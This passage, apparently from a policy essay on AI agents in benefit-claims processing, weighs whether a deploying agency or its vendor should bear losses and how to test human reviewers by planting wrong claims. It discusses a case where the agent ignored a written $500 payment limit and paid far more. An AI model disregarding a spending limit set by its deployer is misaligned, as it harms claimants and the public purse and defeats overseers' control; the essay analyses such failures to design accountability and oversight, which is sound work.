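Planting errors is a more direct test. The agency could add ten wrong claims to the queue over a few months, with the payment service set to block them even if approved. An official who catches 90% of errors would find at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time, while one who approves everything would find none. The agency should use the results first to adjust caseloads and screens. If it used them only to discipline clerks, it would be creating the crumple zone Elish describes, and clerks might start rejecting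 sound claims to protect themselves.

### Should the deployer or the vendor answer?

One view is that the deployer should answer, because it chose to use an agent for this work and decided what the agent could do. Workday's defence depends on a similar argument about its customers. The opposing view is that vendors should answer for behaviour that buyers cannot inspect. Chang argues that an employer using a vendor's hiring system has enough control for the vendor to count as its legal agent, even though the employer cannot see the vendor's decision rules or supervise them as they run. The employer can still end the contract, switch features off, audit results and override decisions. Those powers are also a reason to hold the employer responsible, provided that its contract includes them.

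The agency's responsibility as deployer is clearest for the broad credential and the unread approval. The agency controlled both, and it would have less reason to fix either if the vendor had to pay for the resulting harm. The case for holding the agency responsible is much weaker for a bug in the harness. Making the agency pay would not give it access to the vendor's code, and the vendor would have less reason to test that code.

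The ignored instruction is the hardest case. The agency could not inspect the model, but it could still have known that a written instruction can fail, and it could have enforced the $500 limit in its own payment service at little cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses from accidents should generally fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. For a simple spending limit, that is usually the agency, but the vendor could probably have prevented the mistake that turned $500 into $5,000 more cheaply, because it can test and improve the agent's calculations for all its customers.

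This reasoning holds only if the agency knew that the limit was just an instruction. If the vendor disclosed this before the sale, the agency had a fair chance to add its own rule. But a vendor that said the limit was enforced in code, or refused to say, should bear the loss, because the agency then had no reason to add a rule or could not tell whether it needed one. Vendors could fairly object that they cannot price unlimited losses on payments whose size their customers choose. A cap tied to the payment limit would address much of that objection. A cap of $100, like the minimum in some consumer terms, would leave the buyer with almost all of the loss.

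Neither view gives a good answer when the logs don't show who was at fault. If either the agency or the vendor always paid, the other would have little reason to keep good records. It would be fairer for the loss to fall on whichever party had agreed to keep the missing record. The claimant should not have to wait while they resolve this. Once an official has checked the figure against the original file, the agency should correct the award and handle any repayment itself, then settle the rest with its vendor.
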